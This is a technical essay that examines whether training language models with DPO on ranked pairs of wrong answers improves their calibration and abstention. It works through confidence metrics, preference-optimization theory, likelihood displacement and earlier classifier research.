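# Does learning to rank errors teach language models what they do not know?

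## Ranking mistakes, and how a model's uncertainty is measured

A wrong-over-wrong pair consists of two incorrect answers to the same question, with a label marking which is less wrong. For example, if the shortest path between two points in a network has length 5, paths of length 8 and 11 are both wrong answers, but the path of length 8 is less wrong. Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024), who give this example in *Varying Shades of Wrong*, trained a language model on such pairs. They found that it then gave more correct answers and that, on average, the probabilities it attached to its answers were closer to how often it was right.

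The improvement in those probabilities is hard to explain, because a wrong-over-wrong pair contains no correct answer and no information on whether the model could have found one. The training may have only shifted the numbers. It may instead have let the model's output draw on a signal of doubt that the model already computed internally, or led the model to compute a better signal. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to withhold answers it is likely to get wrong. Telling these possibilities apart requires some vocabulary, most of it older than language models.

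### Why train on wrong answers

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token, then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Developers often tune such a model with preference training: they show it two answers to a question and adjust it to favor the better one. In the usual case this is a right-over-wrong pair, a correct answer set against an incorrect one. A common method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let r stand for the logarithm of an answer's probability under the model divided by its probability under the frozen copy. For each pair, DPO minimizes

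−log σ( β · [ r(preferred) − r(rejected) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the frozen copy restrains the model. Only the difference between the two r's enters the formula. The loss can therefore fall while both answers lose probability. When both are wrong that is what one would hope for, though nothing in the formula enforces it.

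Wrong-over-wrong pairs are practical when correct answers are missing. Yao and colleagues point to theorem proving and to reasoning in languages with little training text. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, add tasks where good answers are too expensive to collect and tasks beyond present human expertise. They also use a deliberately artificial experiment to show that the order between two poor answers can teach something neither answer contains. Their starting model wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced the number to 4.4. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the number to 81.1, and reversing the preference cut it to 1.1. On real tasks the effect was much smaller. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5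 when it learned to prefer weak models' answers over still weaker ones, and fell to 56.1 when it imitated the preferred answers. These answers were weak but not necessarily wrong. The results make it plausible that a ranking of mistakes carries usable information, but they concern the model's skill and don't address its confidence.

Yao and colleagues reason that a model which learns to separate degrees of wrongness makes finer distinctions between answers, so its confidence should become more reliable. They also suggest that it learns "a better representation space for correct and incorrect responses". But each pair shows only which of two answers to the same question is better. To know its limits, a model has to tell which questions it can answer at all. It could learn to prefer the path of length 8 to the path of length 11 without learning which networks are too large for it.

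### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Sequence probability is the probability a model assigns to an exact string. It is the product of the probabilities of the string's tokens, which the model already computes when it generates text. Long answers get small products, and an answer that can be phrased many ways splits its probability among the phrasings, so the measure is easiest to interpret when answers are short. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026), which compares English with sixteen African languages, uses multiple-choice questions and measures only the probabilities of the option letters, scaled to add up to one.

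Verbalized confidence is what a model says when asked how sure it is. Measuring it requires no access to the model's probabilities, but the result depends heavily on how one asks. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, with one point for a correct answer and two points off for an error. The highest rank correlation between any two formats was 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, and in 27% of those cases the same model passed when given the option.

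Sampling agreement means asking a model the same question several times, say ten, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The share of samples that give the most common answer serves as the confidence. With free text, this requires a way to decide which answers count as the same. Semantic entropy, one of the methods that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) surveys, groups samples with the same meaning by checking whether the answers imply each other, then measures how widely the probability spreads over the groups. Ten samples give a coarse scale and take about ten times as much compute as one answer.

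The fourth reading, the linear probe, requires access to the model's internals. A researcher collects hidden states from many answers already marked right or wrong, then fits a list of weights w and an offset b so that σ(w · h + b) predicts whether the answer with hidden state h is correct. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this formula and fits a separate probe at each layer. Unlike the other three readings, which measure the model's output, a probe measures what a researcher could extract from the model using those marks, and the model need not use any of it. This is why *LUMOS* (2026) uses a probe to gauge what a model retains independently of its final output.

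### Scoring the confidence

Two hypothetical models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer. Model B assigns 90% confidence to fifty answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% to the other fifty, 15 of which are right.

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence. Calibration is usually summarized by the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the answers. Model A has one group and no gap, so its ECE is 0. Model B has no gap in its upper half, but in its lower half it gives 50% confidence and is right 30% of the time. That 20-point gap covers half the answers, so its ECE is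 0.10.

By that measure A is the better model, although its confidence carries no information about any particular answer. Grimbly makes the same point with a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence for every answer. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, add that ECE is a biased estimate of the true calibration error, and that the bias can differ from model to model.

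The Brier score repairs part of this. It is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. It is also a proper score, which means, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains, that a forecaster cannot expect to do better by reporting anything other than an honest best estimate. Model A scores 0.24 and model B 0.17. The reason B wins becomes visible in a split that goes back to Murphy in 1973:

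Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the share of right answers and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for both models. Resolution is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, so it is large when the confidence levels separate groups whose accuracy differs. Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. Model B loses 0.02 through reliability and gains 0.09 through resolution, while both terms are zero for Model A.

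A third measure, discrimination, uses only the order of the confidence values. It is abbreviated AUROC (for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. Each model has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. For B, the correct answer has higher confidence in 1,575 pairs and the two tie in 750, so its AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400 = 0.81. For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers this measure for verbalized confidence and sampling agreement, because either can rank answers sensibly even if its numbers are not accurate probabilities. AUROC compares answers to different questions, so it tests the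 across-question signal that a wrong-over-wrong pair does not directly supply.

Discrimination matters in practice because of selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is its error rate on those, in the terms of *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026). Lower the threshold step by step, plot risk against coverage, and the result is the risk-coverage curve; the area under it summarizes the whole trade in one number. Model B, answering only its more confident half, errs 10% of the time. Model A cannot choose a better half, and its expected error rate stays at 40% however few questions it answers. The savings can be large. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, guaranteed an error rate of 2%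 on a standard image-recognition test, with 99.9% probability, while still answering almost 60% of the cases. (An answer there counted as correct if the true label was among the model's five best guesses.)

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.10 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Reliability (lower is better) | 0 | 0.02 |
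| Resolution (higher is better) | 0 | 0.09 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Error rate when answering half | 40% | 10% |

The same contrast appears in results from Ghosh and colleagues. They recalibrated each measure and compared them on the 842 questions for which they had all the readings. Verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and sampling agreement 0.070, which makes verbalized confidence look almost twice as good. But its resolution was half as large (0.032 against 0.064) and its Brier score was worse (0.171 against 0.147). Verbalized confidence had stayed close to the overall share of right answers, much as model A does.

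### What training could have changed

Suppose, then, that a model's ECE falls after training on wrong-over-wrong pairs. At least three things could have happened.

The least interesting is rescaling, a change in the confidence numbers that leaves their order alone. Let model B give 30% where it used to give 50%. Its ECE drops from 0.10 to 0 and its Brier score from 0.17 to 0.15, yet its AUROC is still 0.81 and its more confident half still contains five errors. This holds in general: *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores can move the AUROC. Grimbly tried it on real models by fitting such a transformation for each model in each language. In the African languages ECE fell from 0.43 to about 0.05. AUROC stayed the same to four decimals, and so did the share of questions the models could answer without exceeding their English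 error rate, a meager 7.5%. A fall in ECE that a one-line correction could have produced is thin evidence that a model has learned anything about its limits. (An unchanged AUROC does not quite prove rescaling, since some answers could move up in the order while others move down. Comparing the order before and after, answer by answer, settles that.)

In a readout change, the hidden states already distinguish likely successes from likely failures, and training makes the output reflect that distinction better. Suppose model A's hidden states had always separated B's two groups of questions while its output stayed at 60%. A probe would find an AUROC of 0.81 both before and after training, while the output's AUROC would rise from 0.50 to 0.81. This could happen in real models. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state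 near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong, while probes reach AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence predicts correctness little better than guessing.

In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that stated confidence p with 2p − p² when its answer was right and −p² when it was wrong. If the chance of being right is q, the expected reward is 2qp − p², which is largest when p equals q. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy barely changed, from 0.345 to 0.358. The hidden states kept much the same geometry, and Guo and colleagues conclude that training sharpened a structure already present in the model. That fits a readout change well, although comparing geometry is a different test from training a new probe for correctness.

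In a representation change, the hidden states contain more information after training about whether the model is right. If this happened in Model A, a probe on its hidden states would have an AUROC of 0.5 before training, no better than chance, and 0.81 afterwards. The test is to fit one probe to the original model and a new one to the trained model, then score both on held-out questions. A new probe is needed because training can move the same information to a different direction in the hidden state, where the old probe would miss it. The questions have to be held out because a hidden state may contain thousands of numbers, enough for a probe to memorize its training examples.

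Other things are easily mistaken for this effect. In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues taught a model to emit a marker of uncertainty in the middle of its reasoning. Its late layers moved away from the original model's, but changed hidden states are not necessarily more informative. *Not One Belief* (2026) also warns that a probe may succeed by learning the task itself instead of revealing what the hidden states encode. One safeguard is to fit a simple classifier to the text alone. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) did so with 202 surface features, such as word statistics and length, and got AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.59, so wording could not account for much there. But Ghosh and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model's sampled answers would disagree, and in nine of eleven factual-recall settings, a classifier that saw only the words of the question did at least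 as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe worked.

Even a careful probe comparison has two limits. First, a linear probe finds only information that a weighted sum can extract, so a higher AUROC may mean only that training made existing knowledge easier to extract. Second, small differences in AUROC are mostly noise unless the test set is large. With 60 right and 40 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so seeing no improvement is weak evidence that there was none.

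### When the answers change too

So far we have assumed that the model gives the same answers before and after training. Its answers usually change, which can severely distort the comparison. Suppose training corrects ten of the errors in the less confident half of model B's answers but leaves every confidence number unchanged. That half is now right 25 times out of 50, which matches the stated 50%. ECE improves from 0.10 to 0, but AUROC worsens from 0.81 to 0.74 because more of the right answers now sit at the low confidence level.

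*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of the problem. If a model attaches the same confidence q to every answer and its accuracy a is lower than q, its ECE is q − a, so each point of accuracy gained removes a point of ECE. In the paper's comparisons between models, larger gaps in accuracy went with larger gaps in ECE (a correlation of −0.67). However, higher accuracy does not always bring lower ECE. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that instruction tuning, the training that makes a model follow requests, raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised ECE by 13.1%. The accuracy of the model in the wrong-answers-only experiment changed too, so its lower ECE could come from better confidence, more right answers, or both.

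Ashukha and colleagues argue that AUROC is no safer. Every model makes its own mistakes, so each AUROC measures success at a different sorting problem, and the two numbers "cannot be directly compared". *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (2023) examined 523 image classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, which suggests that the measure does not systematically favor weak or strong models. But a correlation near zero over hundreds of classifiers is weak evidence about any two models, and Grimbly found a different pattern in language models, where AUROC rose with accuracy along a single curve over 287 combinations of model and language. Ashukha and colleagues' caution therefore seems the better guide for a before-and-after comparison.

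Yang and colleagues propose two ways to reduce the problem. The first is to compare two models only on questions that both get right or both get wrong, which kept a median of 78% of the questions in their experiments. This discards every question on which training turned a wrong answer into a right one or the reverse, and those may be the most interesting. The second is to have both models judge the same pool of candidate answers, which suits probes especially well. *LUMOS* builds its probe data from one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, and a researcher who fixes such a set before training can test the old and new models on identical answers and labels. Ashukha and colleagues' objection then no longer applies, since they accept such comparisons where items and labels stay the same. But the test then measures something slightly different, because how well the hidden states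 separate correct from incorrect answers supplied to the model may not match how well they do so for the model's own answers.

Any comparison of a model before and after training should pair results question by question. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) resamples the test questions many times and keeps each question's before and after results together, so that a sample of easy questions isn't mistaken for an effect of training. The comparison should also measure confidence the same way both times. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 after it, but the first figure came from verbalized confidence and the second from a linear probe. The paper notes this mismatch, which makes it impossible to tell from those two figures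 how much of the increase came from training.

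## Theory: what an order among wrong answers can teach

Working through the DPO loss for a single wrong-over-wrong pair gives no reason to expect that training on such pairs improves calibration. Any improvement would have to come from something this calculation leaves out, such as the network's use of the same parameters to answer every question.

### The loss depends only on a ratio

DPO builds on a model of comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every answer y to a question x a score R(x, y), known in machine learning as a reward. A judge who compares answers a and b then prefers a with probability

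P(a over b) = exp R(x, a) / [ exp R(x, a) + exp R(x, b) ] = σ( R(x, a) − R(x, b) )

Equal rewards make the choice a coin toss, and a lead of 2 gives a an 88% chance.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, asked which language model would earn the highest average reward if it also paid a penalty, of strength β, for departing from its frozen copy. The best model takes the frozen copy's probability for each answer, multiplies it by exp(R/β), and divides by a factor Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

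R(x, y) = β log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

where π is the model's probability and π₀ the frozen copy's. Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But a and b answer the same question, so they share the same Z(x), and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula leads back to the DPO loss, with its terms regrouped:

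−log σ( β log [ π(a|x) / π(b|x) ] − β log [ π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x) ] )

The second term never changes during training. The pair therefore constrains a single quantity, the ratio of the model's probabilities for a and b.

Let c be the correct answer, and let a be less wrong than b. Model 1 gives c a probability of 0.90, a 0.08 and b 0.02. Model 2 gives c a probability of 0, a 0.80 and b 0.20. In both models, a is four times as likely as b. If their frozen copies gave a and b equal probabilities and β is 1, both models have a loss of −log 0.8, or 0.22, even though only Model 1 favors the correct answer. A third model could give a 0.0004 and b 0.0001, put the rest of its probability on gibberish, and still have the same loss.

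Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this property likelihood underdetermination, because adding the same constant to the log-probabilities of both answers does not change the loss. When they rewrite the loss for the full population of answers, it splits into one term that uses the preference labels and another that keeps the model close to its frozen copy and needs no labels. They trace the underdetermination to the fact that ordinary DPO computes the second term only on the labeled pairs. Computing it over all answers would also determine the absolute probabilities, and their method approximates this by treating all unlabeled answers as a single answer.

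Even with that repair, the model would not learn which unlabeled answer is correct. In Guo, Li and Chen's solution, the model's probability for each unlabeled answer is the same multiple of that answer's probability under the frozen copy. Training would therefore scale the probability of the correct answer c by the same factor as that of every wrong answer that appears in no pair.

### One training step by hand

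Suppose a model has one adjustable number for each answer, its logit, and converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derive raises log π(a) and lowers log π(b) with equal weight. Raising log π(a) alone would raise a's logit and also lower every logit in proportion to its answer's probability. Lowering log π(b) alone would lower b's logit and raise every logit in the same proportion, so the proportional changes cancel. The combined update adds the step size to a's logit, subtracts it from b's, and leaves c's unchanged.

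With a step of size one, the two models change as follows.

| | c (correct) | a (less wrong) | b (more wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 before | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Model 1 after | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Model 2 before | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Model 2 after | 0 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Model 1's confidence in the correct answer falls, and model 2's confidence in a wrong answer rises to nearly 1. The two rows can also be read as one model facing two questions, one that it can answer and one that it can't. The step lowers its confidence in its top answer from 0.90 to 0.80 on the question it gets right, and raises it from 0.80 to 0.97 on the question it gets wrong. The model is now more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, and its Brier score has worsened from 0.325 to 0.488.

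The result depends on the starting probabilities. Suppose a model gives b 0.55, c 0.40 and a only 0.05. The same step lowers b to 0.27 and raises c to 0.54 and a to 0.18. The correct answer, c, is now the most probable, although no training pair contained it. It gains because b, which started with much more probability than a, loses more than a gains. For small steps, c gains whenever the model initially gives the more wrong answer a higher probability than the less wrong one.

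So training on errors alone can raise accuracy even in this simple setup, but it cannot specifically favor the correct answer. The answers outside the pair share the freed probability in proportion to the probability they already had. If a third wrong answer had held the 0.40 instead of the correct answer, it would have gained just as much.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a general risk of preference data. The preferred answer may be worse than what the model would already write, in which case raising its probability does harm. The paper proposes losses that control separately how far each answer's probability rises or falls. For pairs of errors, the obvious choice would be to lower both probabilities, and the worse answer's by more, but standard DPO does not ensure this.

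### Where the lost probability goes

In real training, the preferred answer often loses probability along with the rejected one. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement and produced it using one prompt and two single-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

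They explain this geometrically. A language model stores a vector for every token and computes the token's logit by multiplying that vector with the hidden state. Training on the pair moves the hidden state along the difference between the two tokens' vectors, which raises the logit of any third token to the extent that its vector points the same way. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes what they share, and the remainder may have little to do with the meaning of "No".

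Through the same geometry, training on a wrong-over-wrong pair can also favor the correct answer. Suppose the vectors of the worse answer b, the better answer a and the correct answer c lie on a line at positions 1, 2 and 3. The difference between a and b points upward along the line, so c gains more than an answer at position 0 would, even though c never appeared in training. If c were at 0, it would fall behind instead. Whether ranking errors improves accuracy therefore depends partly on whether the direction from "more wrong" to "less wrong" also leads toward "right" in that model. This may be likely for path lengths or the number of blanks filled correctly, but it is much less obvious for two false dates of birth.

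Training on pairs of answers of one kind doesn't reliably shift probability to the opposite kind, so ranking two wrong answers can't be counted on to make right ones more likely. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own answers. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, and the share of requests that the model refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. That result alone might suggest that pairs of one type strengthen the opposite type. But when the researchers trained only on pairs of two compliant answers, refusals fell again instead of rising. A question also usually has many more wrong answers than right ones to which probability could shift.

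Razin and colleagues predicted which pairs cause the most displacement. Their score adds up the hidden states along each answer, takes the inner product of the two sums, and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A high score means that the model represents the two answers similarly. They sorted a preference dataset by this score, trained on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking, and found that training on higher-scoring subsets always lowered the probability of the preferred answers more. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict displacement. Two failed attempts at the same problem by the same model could plausibly score high, so displacement may well be strong in wrong-over-wrong training.

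Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, found a second way that probability moves, called the squeezing effect. Suppose four answers have probabilities 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and a gradient step of size one only pushes down the last. Its logit drops by 0.98, while each other answer's logit rises by that answer's probability. The new probabilities are 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.004. Most of the top answer's gain came from the second and third answers, because the rejected answer had only 0.02 to lose. The less likely the rejected answer is at the start, the more probability moves from the other answers to the top one.

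In the hand calculation with c, a and b, these proportional pushes canceled because a and b competed for the same position. In longer answers, they cancel only up to the first token where the two texts differ. After that token, the push on the rejected answer acts in a different context from the push on the other answer.

Ren and Sutherland checked this on six models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Under DPO, the probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and their rephrasings all fell. The total log-probability of the model's most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, a larger gain than ordinary fine-tuning produced for the answers in its training data (−130 to −90). The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, so this kind of training can amplify whatever predictions the model already favored.

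Later papers found the same pattern in other settings. *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) reports it for pairs of correct and incorrect programs. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports it in models that take both images and text, and attributes it to rejected answers that are too easy to reject. *MaPPO* (2025) weakens the push on the rejected answer to limit the damage, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to reinforcement learning on answers the model generates during training. Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on both answers before DPO starts, so that the rejected one is no longer improbable. In a pair of errors both answers are wrong, so this step would train the model to write wrong answers.

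A fall in ECE could also have a less encouraging explanation: squeezing, which raises the model's confidence in its most probable answer whether that answer is right or wrong. This lowers ECE if the model was underconfident and raises it if the model was overconfident. If the effect were about equally strong on all questions, it would amount to rescaling confidence and would hardly change AUROC. Pairs of self-generated errors should cause less squeezing than pairs of errors from other models, because a model's own samples tend to have a fairly high probability under that model. DPO does not always improve calibration, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that it made calibration worse in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

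### How judging closeness could help with judging correctness

The more hopeful explanation begins with the unrealistic part of the hand calculation, which gave every answer a logit of its own. In a neural network, an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of others. Ren and Sutherland write the change at an observed question o, after one step of size η on a training example u, as approximately

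Δ log π(· | o) = −η · A(o) · K(o, u) · G(u)

G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits on the training example. K measures how strongly the model's parameters link the two cases, and A converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. With independent logits, K is zero between different questions, so training on one cannot affect another. In a real network, K is not zero. When Ren and Sutherland trained a small network on handwritten digits, what it learned about the digit 4 also affected its predictions for images of 9, because the two look alike.

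A preference for a over b similarly spreads to answers that resemble a. In the DPO experiments, rephrasings of the preferred answers lost probability more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected ones, although the model had not trained on either set of rephrasings.

Yao and colleagues' hypothesis about calibration needs this to go much further. Suppose that a path of length 8 beats a path of length 11 because its author added up the edges properly and tried more routes, and that the model's hidden states encode this care. Training would then raise the probability of careful answers in general. Correct answers tend to be careful too, so the model's sequence probability would follow correctness more closely on new questions. This would be a readout change if the hidden states already encoded care and only its influence on the output grew, and a representation change if training made the hidden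 states encode care better. The formula permits both, since K depends on all of the model's parameters, but it can't be used to tell which is more likely.

K also may not link answers by quality. When Ren and Sutherland measured which answers influence one another, they found that the model treated all of the texts written by ChatGPT as very similar, even when their meanings differed greatly. A model trained on ranked errors from several sources could therefore learn to prefer one source's style. This could happen with some of Yao and colleagues' training sets, which were built from the errors of three different models.

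They also compared four ways of labeling the pairs, which differed in how often the answer labeled less wrong really was less wrong. If the order itself taught the model something about correctness, more accurate labels should have improved the outcome. Across their datasets, label accuracy had no significant correlation with the gain in accuracy or in ECE, though there was a clear relationship on one task, writing biographies. Squeezing would explain the lack of correlation, because lowering the probability of either of two unlikely answers raises the probability of the same most likely answer. A handful of points per dataset is too few to settle the question, but an easy control could settle it by training on the same pairs with the labels shuffled and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

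### Whether the model learns the order at all

So far we have assumed that DPO teaches the model the order in its training pairs. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tested this on the models of the time in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They measured ranking accuracy, which is how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Llama 2 7B Chat, Zephyr 7B DPO and other tuned models scored below 60% on common preference datasets, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

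The loss permits much better. If a share α of human judges prefers a to b, and training reaches the exact optimum, the model satisfies

π(a|x) / π(b|x) = [ π₀(a|x) / π₀(b|x) ] · [ α / (1 − α) ]^(1/β)

With β = 0.1, a modest majority of 60% already multiplies the frozen copy's ratio by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. Using this formula, Chen and colleagues calculated that Zephyr should typically have ranked 98% of pairs correctly on one dataset, once they adjusted for the length of the answers. It managed 54%. (For errors whose order is beyond dispute, such as path lengths, α is 1 and the ideal ratio is infinite. Even then the formula has no place for c.)

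The gap arises because real training stops long before the optimum, and because the loss measures progress from the frozen copy. At the first step, every pair has the same loss, log 2 (about 0.693), and gets the same weight, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. Making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one lowers the loss just as well when the preferred answer is already ahead as when it is behind. If the frozen copy considers the rejected answer k times as likely as the preferred one, the model ranks them correctly only once the loss on that pair falls to −log σ(β log k) or less.

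For short answers, this is easy to achieve. With k = 4 and β = 0.1, the loss has to fall only from 0.693 to 0.626. But small differences per token multiply over a long answer. If the rejected answer is on average 1.22 times as likely per token, and both answers have 100 tokens, k is nearly 500 million, and the loss has to fall to 0.127. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on human preferences between dialogues. In the Pythia run that they show in detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the model initially ranked wrongly when the loss on held-out data reached its minimum.

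Later work links this stubbornness to training on fixed answers that the model did not write. In models that describe images, *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) finds that a false token which leads before training on fixed pairs tends to keep its lead afterwards. Training on the model's current outputs directly lowers that token's probability and can replace it with a correct one. This agrees with Ren and Sutherland's account, in which lowering the probability of an answer the model would hardly ever give mostly strengthens the answer it would give anyway.

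Experimenters who train a model on ranked errors should therefore report how many of the pairs it ranks correctly before and after training. If that number barely changes while ECE falls, the order among the errors is unlikely to have caused the drop.

### Within one question and across questions

Suppose, finally, that the model does learn the order perfectly. That is a within-question signal, and abstaining well takes an across-question one.

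*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well across questions but not at all within a question. A model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times and the second right once. Its confidence is always 1 on the first question and always 0 on the second. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, because all ten answers to a question have the same confidence.

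The reverse case matters more for ranked errors. The right and wrong answers stay the same, but confidence on the first question is now 0.30 for right answers and 0.20 for wrong ones, and on the second it is 0.90 and 0.80. The AUROC is then 1 within each question but 0.19 over all twenty answers, far worse than guessing. A model that answered only when its confidence was above 0.5 would abstain on the question it can answer and attempt the one it mostly gets wrong.

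The Bradley-Terry model cannot rule this out. As Rafailov and colleagues note, adding a quantity f(x) that depends only on the question to the rewards of all its answers leaves every preference unchanged. Rewards of 12 and 11 for two answers predict the same choice between them as rewards of 2 and 1. DPO fixes f(x) by requiring the probabilities of all answers to sum to one, but this condition does not depend on whether any of the likely answers is correct, and Models 1 and 2 both satisfied it.

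Measurements on real models confirm that a confidence score can be well calibrated yet poor at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of measuring confidence in nine models on four sets of reasoning problems. Asking the model for a plain 0 or 1 gave the best calibration after a simple correction, with an ECE of 0.005, but it scored the right answer above a wrong one to the same question only 52.2% of the time. The probability that the model assigned to the reply "1" had a worse ECE, 0.030, but picked out the right answer in 62.3% of such pairs. When used to weight votes among sampled answers, this probability needed 46% fewer samples than simple majority voting, while the plain 0 or 1 needed 10% fewer.

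Zhou and colleagues measured both signals in five reasoning models, using four scores of how concentrated the model's next-token probabilities are. In all twenty combinations of model and score, the score was better at identifying which questions the model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because the across-question test averages the score over many answers, which removes noise that the within-question test leaves in. But the signals also differ in timing, with information about the question's difficulty present early in the response and the weaker information about the answer's correctness concentrated near the end.

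Ranked errors thus train the signal that these models have less of, which could be a good reason to use them to choose among candidate answers. They could help with abstention only indirectly, through whatever the two signals share inside the model. One could also change the data. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and adds comparisons between answers to different prompts. Labeling an error on one question as worse than an error on another would restrict f(x) directly. But if every answer in the data is wrong, even a complete ranking across all questions doesn't determine how good an answer must be to count as right, and deciding when to abstain requires that threshold.

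## Image and text classifiers trained on graded mistakes

A classifier gives a probability to each class in a fixed list, so we can see how it ranks the wrong answers. Researchers studied that ranking for years before language models learned from pairs of errors. They found that calibration can improve even when training removes the order among wrong classes, and that calibration can become much worse when training enforces that order.

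### What a student learns from wrong classes

A good classifier hardly ever takes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it gives that mistake a far higher probability than taking the car for a carrot. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used such differences to train a small network, the student, to reproduce all the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. The probabilities of wrong classes are often too small to influence training, so distillation first divides both networks' logits z by a temperature T:

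q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

With logits of 10, 4 and 0, the two wrong classes get probabilities of 0.25% and 0.005% at a temperature of T = 1, but 21% and 9% at T = 5. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 errors after ordinary training and 74 when it also had to match the probabilities of its teacher, which made 67 errors.

In a second experiment, Hinton and his coauthors removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student could learn about threes only from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits, where "3" was always wrong. It still got 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test right. It made most of its errors because its bias for "3", a constant added to that class's logit, was much too low. When the researchers raised this constant to the value that worked best on the test set, the student got 98.6% of the threes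 right.

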